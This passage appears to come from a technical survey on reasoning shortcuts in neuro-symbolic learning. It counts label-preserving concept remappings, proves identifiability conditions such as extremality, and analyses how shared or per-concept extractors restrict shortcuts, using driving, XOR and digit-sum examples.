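If a concept vector never occurs in training, no label limits where a map may send it. It can go to any of the $|\mathcal{C}|$ vectors, including those with the wrong label. The count becomes

$$N = \prod_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} |C_{\beta(g)}| \;\times\; |\mathcal{C}|^{\,|\mathcal{C}| - |\mathrm{supp}(G)|}$$

The first product has one factor for each concept vector that occurs, and the second part contributes a factor of $|\mathcal{C}|$ for each vector that does not. When every vector occurs, the formula reduces to the earlier one, because each class then contributes the factor $|C_y|$ exactly $|C_y|$ times.

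*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives the same argument, but its printed formulas contain a slip. The formulas take the product over concept vectors but also raise each factor to the power of the class size. For the driving task with complete data, this would give $27^3 = 19{,}683$ label-preserving maps, although only 256 maps exist. Dropping the exponent corrects the formulas.

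Suppose the training images never show a red light and a pedestrian together. The vector (0,0) can map only to itself, (0,1) and (1,0) can each map to three vectors, and (1,1) can now map to any of the four, so $N = 1 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 36$. If the images instead never show an empty road, $N = 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 108$. The second gap is worse because "go" has only one concept vector, so a single empty road labelled "go" would determine which vector an optimal model assigns to all empty roads. In general, removing a vector with label $y$ from the training data multiplies the count by $|\mathcal{C}| / |C_y|$.

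Of the 35 shortcuts in the first case, 32 misread at least one training scene, and the other three misread only the scene missing from training. A high count can come from either problem. Dropping the factors for missing vectors counts only the different ways of reading the training images, which leaves 9 of the 36.

The distinction matters when training covers few combinations. In a 2023 digit-sum experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs. If the extractor could learn any map, the 84 missing pairs alone would contribute a factor of $100^{84} = 10^{168}$, far larger than the whole count for complete data. That factor counts the possible ways to map pairs the model has never seen, so it doesn't measure how badly the model reads the pairs it was trained on.

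### When the labels identify the concepts

The labels rule out every deterministic shortcut only if $N = 1$. Since $N$ is a product of whole numbers, every factor must then be 1. A missing vector contributes the factor $|\mathcal{C}|$, which is at least 2 whenever there is anything to learn, so no vector may be missing. A vector that occurs contributes the size of its label class, so it must be alone in that class. With an unrestricted extractor, the concepts are therefore identifiable only if every label has exactly one concept vector and every concept vector occurs in training. A rule that gives each concept vector a different label is called *injective*.

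Few useful rules are injective, because a label usually summarises the concepts. A stop-or-go label has two values, so it can separate at most two concept vectors, enough for only one yes-or-no concept. The full BDD-OIA task has four yes-or-no actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts, so there are at most 16 combinations of actions but $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ combinations of concepts. The traffic rules exclude some concept combinations as contradictory (a road can't be both clear and obstructed), but the rule could be injective only if at most 16 remained.

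An injective rule would also defeat much of the purpose of learning from labels, because recording the labels would amount to annotating the concepts. In the driving task, the label would have to distinguish "stopped for a light", "stopped for a pedestrian", "stopped for both" and "went".

The formula depends on the training data only through the support, so more data of the same kind cannot replace injectivity. Once all four driving scenes occur, $N$ stays at 27 however many images are added. Before that, a new image lowers the count only if it shows a missing combination.

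Marconato and colleagues tested the effect of complete data in 2023 by training networks on all eight combinations of three-bit XOR. They gave the networks the true bits as input, so perception posed no difficulty. Every near-optimal model they collected had learned a shortcut, whether it used DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks. On sums of two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs in the training set, the share of near-optimal models with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

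The digit results also show that the number of maps does not determine how likely a shortcut is. If training picked one of the $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ maps uniformly at random, the chance of getting the correct one would be negligible, yet about one in six of the Semantic Loss models learned it. Training evidently reaches some maps far more often than others, possibly because most of the counted maps assign the same digit different values depending on its neighbour, which is a complicated function to learn. The formula gives every map equal weight, so it can be used to prove that a shortcut is possible, but not to estimate how likely it is.

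The count also does not measure harm. With 15 of the 27 maps in the driving task, the ambulance from the earlier example, which should stop only for pedestrians, drives at a pedestrian in at least one scene. Four maps, the identity and three shortcuts, give the correct action in all four scenes. Those three shortcuts misreport red lights only when a pedestrian is present, and the ambulance has to stop then anyway.

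### Combining and reversing remappings

With full support, the label-preserving maps have a structure that the count alone does not reveal. Applying one of them after another always gives a third. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ both preserve labels, then for every concept vector $g$

$$\beta\big(\alpha_2(\alpha_1(g))\big) = \beta\big(\alpha_1(g)\big) = \beta(g)$$

The first step holds because $\alpha_2$ preserves the label of every vector, including $\alpha_1(g)$, and the second because $\alpha_1$ preserves the label of $g$. The set of label-preserving maps is therefore closed under composition.

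The first step needs full support. Suppose again that (1,1) never occurs in training. Let $\alpha_1$ send (0,1) to (1,1), let $\alpha_2$ send (1,1) to (0,0), and let each fix every other vector. $\alpha_1$ is label-preserving because (0,1) and (1,1) both lead to "stop", and $\alpha_2$ is label-preserving because the data do not constrain where (1,1) goes. But applying $\alpha_1$ and then $\alpha_2$ sends (0,1), a lone pedestrian, to (0,0), an empty road, which changes the label from "stop" to "go".

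Some of the maps are invertible, meaning that they send different vectors to different vectors and can therefore be reversed. With full support, the inverse of a label-preserving map also preserves labels:

$$\beta\big(\alpha^{-1}(g)\big) = \beta\big(\alpha(\alpha^{-1}(g))\big) = \beta(g)$$

The invertible maps therefore form a *group*, a set of transformations that contains the identity, the inverse of each member and every combination of members. Each of them rearranges the vectors within their label classes. A class of $M$ vectors has $M!$ arrangements, so the size of the group is

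$$\prod_y |C_y|!$$

For two-bit XOR this gives $2! \cdot 2! = 4$ of the 16 maps:

- the identity
- the map that exchanges (0,1) and (1,0), which swaps the two bits
- the map that exchanges (0,0) and (1,1) and also exchanges (0,1) and (1,0), which flips both bits
- the map that exchanges only (0,0) and (1,1), which flips both bits and then swaps them

These are the four solutions in the early DeepProbLog experiment with pairs of coins. For three-bit XOR, 65,536 remappings keep every label correct, and $4! \cdot 4! = 576$ of them are invertible.

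Of the driving task's 27 maps, $3! \cdot 1! = 6$ are invertible. One of these swaps "red light" and "pedestrian". It loses no information, so an engineer who discovered it could correct the extractor by exchanging the two outputs, without retraining. The other 21 maps merge at least two scenes. If a model predicts "red light" for a red light, a pedestrian or both together, nothing computed from its concept predictions can distinguish the three scenes. The engineer cannot determine from stop-or-go labels which of the 27 maps the model has learned, so correcting even an invertible shortcut requires other information.

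### Automating the count

If the extractor can learn every map, the closed form requires only the sizes of the label classes. If it cannot, for example because it processes each concept separately, the choices for different vectors depend on one another and the product no longer applies. A computer can still count the maps if the conditions are translated into logic.

In the driving task, each ordered pair of concept vectors has a true-or-false variable, which is true if the map sends the first vector to the second. Four vectors give 16 variables. One set of conditions requires each vector to have exactly one destination, and another rules out destinations with the wrong label, such as sending (0,1) to (0,0). Each way of setting the variables that satisfies all the conditions describes one label-preserving map, and there are 27 such maps. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is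 called *model counting*, and specialised solvers do it without listing the assignments one at a time.

Bortolotti and colleagues automated this approach in 2024 as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks, data generators and metrics for studying reasoning shortcuts. Their tool, countrss, takes the rules and the concept vectors in the support, builds the formula and passes it to a solver. It can count exactly or, for harder tasks, approximately. It needs no trained network, so a designer can check a task before collecting images for it.

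Their demonstration uses three-bit AND and XOR. With complete data the tool finds 6 maps for AND and 24 for XOR, far fewer than the 823,543 and 65,536 in the table. The numbers are consistent with a smaller set of candidates, in which each learned bit depends on a different true bit. There are 6 ways to pair the learned bits with the true ones, and each pair has 4 possible functions (copy the bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1), which makes $6 \cdot 4^3 = 384$ candidates. AND requires copying all three bits, which leaves only the 6 pairings. XOR also allows flipping any two bits, which gives 4 options for each pairing and 24 in total. Both totals include the identity, so there are 5 and 23 shortcuts, although the paper describes all 6 and all 24 as shortcuts.

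With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. For AND it rises to 48 if the example has label 1 and to 336 if it has label 0. An AND label of 1 is more informative because only one combination of bits produces it.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the complete-data counts that XOR is more ambiguous than AND, which is true for their restricted candidates. With an unrestricted extractor, AND is more ambiguous, because any of the seven vectors in its larger class can then be mapped to any other. A count is therefore meaningful only if we state which maps the extractor can learn.

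The choice of variables also limits what a solver can count. To keep the formula small, countrss describes a map by a matrix with a row and a column for each value of each concept. Three bits have six values in total, and each column has exactly one entry equal to 1, so there are at most $6^6 = 46{,}656$ matrices. That is too few to represent the 65,536 maps for three-bit XOR, although the paper says this encoding would recover the unrestricted count if its extra restrictions were removed. Representing all the maps requires a row and a column for each complete concept vector, as in the 16-variable version of the driving task.

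That larger encoding quickly becomes infeasible. With the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA, it would need $(2^{21})^2$ variables, or about 4.4 trillion. The compact encoding would need only $42^2 = 1{,}764$ for the matrix, but the formula must also contain a copy of the rules for every distinct concept vector in the training data. BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images, so there could be thousands of copies. In the worst case, the running time of every known exact method for model counting also grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

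Bortolotti and colleagues leave scaling to larger tasks for future work. Their tool covers every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, which they treat as not meeting the theorem's assumptions. However, the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists BDD-OIA as meeting them.

A designer who only wants to know whether a shortcut exists does not need to count. If the extractor is unrestricted, a shortcut exists whenever two concept vectors have the same label or the training data lack a vector. If the extractor is restricted, the designer can add a condition that excludes the identity and use a solver to find one solution. This is usually much easier than counting all the solutions, and it produces a specific shortcut, such as the swap of pedestrians and red lights, that the designer can inspect before training.

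## When excluding deterministic shortcuts excludes all shortcuts

Each of the 27 maps in the driving task assigns one learned vector to every true vector. A network outputs probabilities, so it can instead spread them over several vectors. Suppose a model gives (1,0) a probability of 0.7 and (0,1) a probability of 0.3 on every image of a lone pedestrian, and predicts the correct vector for all other scenes. Both vectors lead to "stop", so probabilistic logic gives "stop" a probability of 1 and the model is optimal. This model is not one of the 27 maps, but it is still dangerous, because in the ambulance that should stop only for pedestrians, the same extractor would give "stop" a probability of 0.3 for those images.

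A reasoning shortcut is *non-deterministic* if it spreads the probability of at least one ground-truth vector over several learned vectors. The 0.7 in the example could be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many such shortcuts. A designer who has shown that a task has no deterministic shortcuts still needs to know whether it has non-deterministic ones.

### The shape of the set of optima

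Under probabilistic logic, $\alpha(g)$ assigns the correct label class a probability equal to the model's average probability of the correct label on images with vector $g$. For an optimal model this average must be 1, so for every $g$ in the support, $\alpha(g)$ puts all its probability inside that class. It can divide the probability within the class in any way, regardless of the division for other vectors.

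The possible distributions over $M$ vectors form a *simplex*, which is a point for $M=1$, a line segment for $M=2$, a triangle for $M=3$ and a tetrahedron for $M=4$. Its dimension is $M-1$, and each corner puts all the probability on one vector. In the driving task, an optimal remapping has only one possible distribution for (0,0), but it can send each of the three "stop" vectors to any point in a triangle. The optima therefore form a product of simplices with dimension $0+2+2+2=6$. Each corner of the product combines one corner from each simplex, so there are $1\cdot3\cdot3\cdot3=27$ corners, which are the deterministic optima. The set of all remappings, optimal or not, has dimension 12 and 256 corners.

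If (1,1) never appears in the data, it can be remapped in any way, so its triangle becomes a tetrahedron. The dimension rises to 7 and the number of corners to 36, which matches the earlier count. For the sum of two digits with complete data, the set of optima has dimension 570, while the set of all remappings has dimension 9,900.

Every point in a product of simplices is a weighted average of the product's corners. This let Marconato and colleagues prove in 2023 that, under probabilistic logic and the usual assumptions about the data, every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optima. For example, the model at the start of this section mixes the identity, with weight 0.3, and the map that misreads only lone pedestrians, with weight 0.7. In six dimensions, a mixture needs at most seven corners.

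If the set of optima has two corners, every point on the line segment between them is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optima. The 2023 paper draws this conclusion for tasks with at least two deterministic shortcuts, but one is enough, because the identity is also a corner. Conversely, a product of simplices with only one corner is a single point, so if the identity is the only deterministic optimum, it is the only optimum.

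The weights of a mixture need not be unique. Suppose a remapping sends both (0,1) and (1,0) to an even mixture of the two and leaves the other vectors alone. At least three combinations of deterministic maps produce it:

- the identity and the swap, with weight 1/2 each
- the map that sends both vectors to (1,0) and the map that sends both to (0,1), with weight 1/2 each
- all four of these maps, with weight 1/4 each

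The models behind these combinations can keep different amounts of information. One extractor might be correct by day and swap the two concepts at night, so anyone who knows the time of day can correct its output. Another might report a red light for either concept by day and a pedestrian for either at night, so knowing the time of day does not help. If half the images of each scene are taken at night, both extractors have the same remapping, so an engineer cannot tell from the remapping whether the concepts are recoverable.

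### Extremality and the identifiability theorem

The argument so far needs a linear inference layer. Bortolotti and colleagues gave a weaker condition in 2025, which they call *extremality*. As before, $\omega$ is the layer's behaviour on distributions. Let $\delta_c$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on $c$. The layer satisfies extremality if, for any two vectors $c$ and $c'$ whose most probable labels differ and for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1,

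$$\max_y \omega\big(\lambda\delta_c + (1-\lambda)\delta_{c'}\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \omega(\delta_c)_y,\; \max_y \omega(\delta_{c'})_y\Big)$$

Mixing two vectors with different labels always produces a less confident label than the more confident of the two vectors does.

The theorem covers models that learn the rules as well as the concepts. When the rules are fixed, it applies to tasks in which the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. If such a task has no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies extremality, every predictor that attains maximum likelihood has the identity as its remapping, so its extractor is correct on almost every training input.

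The proof is short when the extractor can learn any map. The absence of deterministic shortcuts then means that every concept vector occurs in training and has a label of its own. Now suppose that an optimal remapping sends some $g$ to a mixture of two vectors, $c$ and $c'$. At most one of them has the correct label. There are two ways in which an extractor could produce the mixture:

1. It is certain on each image but outputs $c$ on some images and $c'$ on others. The label is then wrong on at least one of these groups of images.
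2. It divides its probability between $c$ and $c'$ on individual images. Extremality then keeps the highest label probability on those images below 1.

Neither extractor is optimal, so the remapping must be deterministic, and the only deterministic candidate is the identity.

The inequality has to be strict, because the theorem would be false with "$\le$". The paper states the condition with "$\le$" but uses "$<$" in the proof. Suppose the only concept is "red light" and the car stops exactly when there is one. A layer that takes the more probable value of the concept and returns its label with certainty satisfies the weak inequality. With this layer, an extractor that gives every red light a probability of 0.6 gets every label right with certainty, but its remapping is not the identity.

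The proof also leaves a gap, because it considers mixtures of two deterministic maps and extremality restricts only mixtures of two vectors. A layer could lose confidence on every such mixture and still give some label a probability of 1 for a mixture of three. This gap does not affect linear layers, because the argument from label classes covers mixtures of any number of vectors.

For an unrestricted extractor, the theorem applies only to injective rules and complete data, which are rare. It is more useful when the architecture restricts what the extractor can learn. With a linear layer, a deterministic map preserves labels if it uses only vectors that some optimal mixture gives positive probability. Suppose that, for every mixture the restricted extractor can learn, it can also learn such a map other than the identity. Then excluding the deterministic shortcuts still excludes the mixtures.

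Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with fixed rules on pairs of digits, using one network to read both digits. When the labels were sums, a task with no shortcuts in this setup, the average F1 score was 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts. When the labels recorded only whether the sum was odd or even, a task with many shortcuts, the label score was 0.99 but the concept score fell to 0.43. These results agree with the theorem, but a high score on one task doesn't prove that training will always find the optimum.

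### Which inference layers satisfy extremality

For a linear layer with deterministic rules, mixing two vectors with different labels assigns probability $\lambda$ to one label and $1-\lambda$ to the other. Both are below 1, so extremality holds. The 2025 paper shows this for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and a related architecture called Semantic Probabilistic Layers. It also covers Deep Symbolic Learning, which picks the most probable concept vector and looks up its label in a table. That resembles the layer in the counterexample above, but the paper treats the chosen vector as the extractor's output, so the layer never receives a mixture from a single image.

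Concept bottleneck models predict concepts and then labels, usually with a layer that scores each label instead of applying rules. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For a mixture of concept vectors, the layer averages their scores before applying the softmax.

Consider the version of the driving task with four labels: "stopped for a light", "stopped for a pedestrian", "stopped for both" and "went". Suppose the layer gives (1,0) a score of 10 for "light", 6 for "both" and −10 for the other two labels, and gives (0,1) the same scores with "light" and "pedestrian" exchanged. An even mixture of the two vectors has a score of 0 for "light" and for "pedestrian", 6 for "both" and −10 for "went". The label "both" therefore wins with a probability of

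$$\frac{e^6}{e^0 + e^0 + e^6 + e^{-10}} \approx 0.995$$

The table compares this layer with probabilistic logic and with a second softmax layer, which keeps the top scores of 10 but sets all other scores to 6. Each entry is the highest label probability.

| Extractor's output | Probabilistic logic | First softmax layer | Second softmax layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) with certainty | 1 | 0.982 | 0.948 |
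| (0,1) with certainty | 1 | 0.982 | 0.948 |
| Half (1,0), half (0,1) | 0.5 | **0.995** | 0.440 |

The first softmax layer fails extremality because the mixture gives a more confident label than either vector alone. An extractor could never output (1,1) and instead use that mixture for every scene with both a red light and a pedestrian. Its labels would be almost perfect, even though this task has no deterministic shortcuts.

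Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a softmax layer satisfies extremality if its scores meet two conditions for some number $M$ larger than the number of labels minus one. For every concept vector, the top label must lead each other label by at least $\log M$, and the scores of the other labels must differ by at most $\log M$. The second layer meets both conditions with $\log M = 4$. The first also has a lead of 4, but its other scores differ by up to 16.

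A softmax never outputs exactly 1, so these models can only approach maximum likelihood. Making the scores larger does not fix the first layer, because multiplying them all by ten brings its highest output extremely close to 1 for the mixture as well as for the two single vectors. The problem cannot arise with only two labels, such as "stop" and "go", because the difference between their scores changes at a constant rate as the mixture changes, so its absolute value is largest at one of the single vectors.

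### Why architectures share only some optima

The rule-based architectures have the same deterministic optima, because the rules alone determine the result at the corners. Between the corners, each architecture computes the result differently.

For the driving rule, the product logic of Logic Tensor Networks combines the degrees of the two concepts with the earlier formula $a+b-ab$, while Łukasiewicz logic, another common fuzzy logic, uses $\min(1, a+b)$. Their values for two mixtures on a "stop" image are:

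| Extractor's output | Probabilistic logic | Product fuzzy logic | Łukasiewicz logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1,0), half (0,1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Half (1,1), half (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each concept has a degree of one half in both mixtures, so neither fuzzy logic can distinguish them. Product logic falls short of the best possible value in the first row, but this does not violate extremality because both vectors lead to "stop". The Łukasiewicz value in the second row violates extremality because it is the best possible value even though the mixture includes a vector with the wrong label. An extractor could therefore put half its probability on an empty road in every "stop" image and still attain that value.

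Abductive Learning has no stable mixtures of this kind because its training target is always a single concept vector, which pushes the extractor towards deterministic predictions.

Some non-deterministic optima are shared by all three logics in the table. For example, if an extractor is certain of "red light" and gives "pedestrian" a probability of one half, "stop" has a value of 1 under each logic. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss usually predict each concept independently. If $r$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the two concepts, such a network gives an empty road a probability of $(1-r)(1-q)$, which is zero only if $r$ or $q$ equals 1. On a single "stop" image, the only optimal mixtures are therefore those that are certain of at least one concept. The network can't produce the even mixture of (1,0) and (0,1) on any one image, though it can as an average over images.

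### When the concepts do not determine the label

The guarantee also depends on determinism. Suppose the only concept is the colour of a traffic light, and drivers always stop at red, never at green, and half the time at amber. The three colours have different label distributions, so the identity map is the only deterministic optimum.

But there is another optimum, in which the extractor gives red and green a probability of one half each on every image of an amber light. A linear layer then gives "stop" a probability of one half, which is correct. Giving amber images only red or only green would not be optimal, so this optimum is not a mixture of deterministic optima. The optimal outputs for amber form a line segment from "certainly amber" to "half red, half green", and only the first endpoint is deterministic. The layer satisfies extremality, because any mixture of two colours lowers the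 highest label probability. A model can therefore still learn a shortcut when the labels are noisy in this way, even if there are no deterministic shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues add that such mixtures may be the only optima, because DeepProbLog, in the form they analyse, gives equal probability to all labels that the rules allow for a concept vector. Suppose the rules allow both labels at amber, but drivers actually stop 70% of the time. If the extractor is certain of amber, the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.5, and certainty about any other colour doesn't give 0.7 either. An extractor that outputs red with probability 0.7 and green with probability 0.3 fits the data perfectly, and so does one that outputs red with 0.4 and amber with 0.6. Both have a higher likelihood than the correct extractor. The rules are correct, since they never forbid anything that drivers do, but the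 layer gives the wrong probabilities to the labels they allow at amber.

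## How a shared or per-concept extractor limits the remappings

The count of 27 label-preserving maps for the driving task assumes that the network can learn any map between concept vectors, but many networks cannot. For example, if a network processes one digit at a time, its prediction for a 4 cannot depend on the digit next to it. Such a limit shrinks $\mathcal{A}$, the set of candidate maps in the counting formula, and rules out every shortcut outside the smaller set without extra data. An architecture can restrict the maps by giving each concept its own map or by using the same map for every object in the input.

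### One map per concept

Suppose that each learned concept depends only on the true concept of the same name. The remapping then splits into separate functions:

$$\alpha(g_1, \dots, g_k) = \big(\alpha_1(g_1), \dots, \alpha_k(g_k)\big)$$

Marconato and colleagues (2023) call a model that extracts each concept separately *disentangled*. Only four functions map a yes-or-no value to a yes-or-no value, so two such concepts have $4 \cdot 4 = 16$ candidate maps instead of 256.

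In the driving task, the identity is the only remapping left. The empty road, (0,0), is the only vector that leads to "go", so it must map to itself, which gives $\alpha_1(0) = 0$ and $\alpha_2(0) = 0$. A lone pedestrian, (0,1), therefore becomes $(0, \alpha_2(1))$, which leads to "stop" only if $\alpha_2(1) = 1$. Similarly, a lone red light requires $\alpha_1(1) = 1$. Swapping the two concepts is no longer possible, because it makes "red light" depend on pedestrians.

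This argument does not depend on the scene with both a red light and a pedestrian. If that scene is missing from the training data, an unrestricted extractor has 36 label-preserving maps, but the only per-concept one is still the identity. The missing scene is then also mapped correctly, because $\alpha(1,1) = (\alpha_1(1), \alpha_2(1)) = (1,1)$. If the empty road is missing instead, 8 of the 16 per-concept maps keep every training label correct, including one that reports both a red light and a pedestrian in every image.

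Building a network that is guaranteed to have per-concept maps is difficult. A dashcam image shows the traffic light and the pedestrian together, and a network that receives the whole image can use any part of it for either output. Using two separate networks doesn't solve this if both receive the whole image, because the one named "red light" can still learn to detect pedestrians.

Predicting the concepts independently does not help either, although the two conditions look alike. DeepProbLog usually assumes the first of these equations, while disentanglement requires the second:

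$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_j p(c_j \mid x) \qquad\qquad p(c \mid g) = \prod_j p(c_j \mid g_j)$$

An extractor that always swaps the two concepts satisfies the first equation but not the second. An engineer could enforce the second by showing one network only the traffic light and the other only the people on the road. This requires locating the lights and the people first, and stop-or-go labels do not contain that information.

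The full BDD-OIA task has the same problem. The 2023 network receives 2,048 features for each image and predicts all 21 concepts together. In their appendix, Marconato and colleagues count the label-preserving maps by multiplying separate counts for the concepts about driving on or stopping, turning left, and turning right, which gives about $10^{903}$. This assumes that each group's learned concepts depend only on that group's true concepts, which the network does not guarantee. Without the assumption, the class of scenes in which the car must stop and may not turn either way would contain $280 \cdot 57 \cdot 57 = 909{,}720$ concept vectors and would alone contribute a factor of more than $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$.

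### One map for all objects

Some inputs consist of several objects of the same kind, each in its own image, such as a pair of handwritten digits. A *shared extractor* is one network that reads each object separately. If $\bar\alpha$ is its map for a single object, the remapping of the whole input is

$$\alpha(g_1, \dots, g_k) = \big(\bar\alpha(g_1), \dots, \bar\alpha(g_k)\big)$$

When all objects share one extractor and each object has $m$ possible values, there are only $m^m$ candidate remappings, regardless of how many objects the input contains. Sharing an extractor makes no sense for the driving task, because detecting red lights and detecting pedestrians are different tasks.

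For the XOR of two bits, both restrictions leave the same two maps, the identity and the map that flips both bits. An extractor that always outputs the same value for a bit cannot work, because changing that bit changes the true label but not the predicted one. The extractor must therefore copy or flip each bit, and it must treat both the same way because flipping only one inverts the predicted label.

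With three bits, the two restrictions allow different remappings. A shared extractor flips all three bits or none, and flipping all three changes the label, so only the identity remains. Separate extractors can also flip any two bits and copy the third, which gives three shortcuts in addition to the identity. In general, counting the identity, separate extractors for $k$ bits allow $2^{k-1}$ remappings, while a shared extractor allows two if $k$ is even and one if $k$ is odd.

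For the sum of two digits with complete data, either restriction is enough to rule out reasoning shortcuts. Separate maps for the two digits could keep all 100 sums correct only by adding a number $t$ to every left digit and subtracting it from every right digit. Both 0 and 9 occur on each side, and the results must stay between 0 and 9, so $t$ must be zero.

The table gives the number of label-preserving maps and the number of candidates for each task when every concept vector occurs in training.

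| Task | Unrestricted | One map per concept | One shared map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 27 of 256 | 1 of 16 | does not apply |
| Two-bit XOR | 16 of 256 | 2 of 16 | 2 of 4 |
| Three-bit XOR | 65,536 of 16,777,216 | 4 of 64 | 1 of 4 |
| Three-bit AND | 823,543 of 16,777,216 | 1 of 64 | 1 of 4 |
| Sum of two digits | about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ of $10^{200}$ | 1 of $10^{20}$ | 1 of $10^{10}$ |

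A shared extractor gives a shared map only if the image of an object does not reveal the object's position. Suppose that in every training example for three-bit XOR, the first bit is blue, the second red and the third black. A single network can then recognise the colour and apply a different map at each position. If it flips the blue and red bits and copies the black ones, every label is correct. If the colours are random, flipping bits by colour fails. For example, a network that flips only blue bits gets the label wrong whenever an odd number of the bits are blue.

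### The 2023 experiment with restricted extractors

In the 2023 experiments on three-bit XOR and digit sums described earlier, Marconato and colleagues collected 30 near-optimal models for each method and task. Between 82.9% and 100% of the models had learned a shortcut, depending on the method and task. The 82.9% figure was probably calculated from a different total, since no number of models out of 30 gives that percentage. When they repeated the training with restricted extractors, the share fell to 0% for all three methods on both tasks.

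The paper calls the restricted models disentangled, meaning that they have one map per concept. Its appendix shows that the experiment used a stronger restriction, a single map shared by all concepts. For XOR, the analysis applies one function $\alpha$ to all three bits, and the restricted network is a linear layer with a weight and a bias. For digits, the unrestricted network receives both images side by side, while the restricted one processes them one at a time.

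For XOR, separate maps would have left four equally good solutions, so a model that reached one of them at random would have learned a shortcut three times out of four. The 0% for XOR is evidence for sharing one extractor, but it does not show that per-concept maps would have been enough. For digit sums, the theory predicts no shortcuts under either restriction, as long as the training set contains all 100 pairs.

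### Digit sums as a graph

Training sets often contain only some of the possible digit pairs. A graph can show what a shared extractor can still learn from them. It has a point for each digit, a line between any two different digits that are paired in the training data, and a loop on any digit paired with itself.

Let $d(a) = \bar\alpha(a) - a$ be the error that the extractor makes on the digit $a$. If the data contain the pair $(a, b)$, the sum is correct only if

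$$\bar\alpha(a) + \bar\alpha(b) = a + b, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d(b) = -d(a)$$

The errors at the two ends of every line therefore have the same size and opposite signs. One digit's error determines the errors of all the digits connected to it through a series of lines, and together these digits form a *component* of the graph.

Suppose a component contains a cycle with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. Going once around the cycle flips the error's sign an odd number of times, so the starting digit $a$ must satisfy $d(a) = -d(a)$. Its error is therefore zero, and so is the error of every other digit in the component. The shortest odd cycle is a loop. For example, the sum 4 + 4 = 8 implies $2\bar\alpha(4) = 8$, so the extractor must read a 4 correctly.

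A component without an odd cycle is *bipartite*, which means that its digits split into two sides, $A$ and $B$, and every line runs from one side to the other. The extractor can add any whole number $t$ to all the digits in $A$ and subtract it from all those in $B$, provided that the results stay between 0 and 9. The number of permitted values of $t$, including zero, is

$$1 + \min(9 - \max A,\; \min B) + \min(\min A,\; 9 - \max B)$$

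The first minimum is the largest possible upward shift of $A$, and the second is the largest possible downward shift. Both can be zero. If the data contain 0 + 1 = 1 and 9 + 1 = 10, then 0 and 9 are on the same side, so that side cannot shift up or down. The extractor must therefore read all three digits correctly, even though the component is bipartite.

The earlier training set with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 has two components, each a single line. The formula gives $1 + 5 + 4 = 10$ possibilities for 4 and 5, and $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ for 3 and 2. The two shifts are independent, so 60 maps on these four digits keep both labels correct. The map in the introductory example sends 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 1 and 2 to 4, which shifts the first component by one and the second by two. Each of the six digits that never occur in training can be read as any of the ten digits, which multiplies the number of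 complete maps by $10^6$.

An unrestricted extractor also has 60 ways to read these two pairs, since ten pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5. Sharing the extractor gives no advantage on this training set because the two sums have no digit in common. The table shows the effect of adding more sums to the data.

| Training sums | Graph | Readings with a shared extractor | Readings with an unrestricted extractor |
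|---|---|---|---|
| 4+5, 3+2 | two separate lines | 60 | 60 |
| 4+5, 3+2, 4+4 | a loop at 4 and a separate line | 6 | 540 |
| 4+5, 3+2, 4+3 | one path, 5–4–3–2 | 6 | 480 |
| 4+5, 3+2, 4+3, 3+5 | a triangle, 3–4–5, with 2 attached | 1 | 4,320 |

Each new sum can constrain the digits in all the others if the extractor is shared. An unrestricted extractor can assign digits to each new pair independently, and several assignments give the correct sum, so the number of possible assignments for the training images grows with each pair.

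This also explains a 2023 result in which Marconato and colleagues trained a shared extractor on only three sums, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. The graph of these sums is the path 2–0–1–3, and the formula allows one nonzero shift, which maps 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. With the Semantic Loss, the model reached an F1 score of 99.5 out of 100 for the sums and 0.0 for the digits, as expected when the shift maps all four digits to wrong values. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also scored 0.0 for the digits, but their label scores were below 70, so the theory of optimal models applies less well to them.

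If the two images go to separate networks, a 4 on the left and a 4 on the right are different points in the graph. Every line runs from the left side to the right, so there are no odd cycles, and the sum 4 + 4 = 8 no longer determines how either network reads a 4. One network can read its digits too high while the other reads its digits too low by the same amount, and only the requirement that digits stay between 0 and 9 can rule this out. Sums of three or more digits need lines that join more than two points, but the errors of the digits in each training example must still add up to zero.

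### A test on repeated values

Loops are useful for other rules as well as for sums. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, based a condition on them that the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues calls *k-unambiguity*. It applies to inputs with $k$ objects of the same kind. An inference layer is $k$-unambiguous if two inputs that each repeat a single value never have the same label unless the value is the same:

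$$\beta^*(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta^*(c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'$$

Digit sums satisfy this because $c + c$ is different for every $c$. Two-bit XOR does not, because (0,0) and (1,1) both have the label 0. Three-bit XOR does, because (0,0,0) has the label 0 and (1,1,1) has the label 1.

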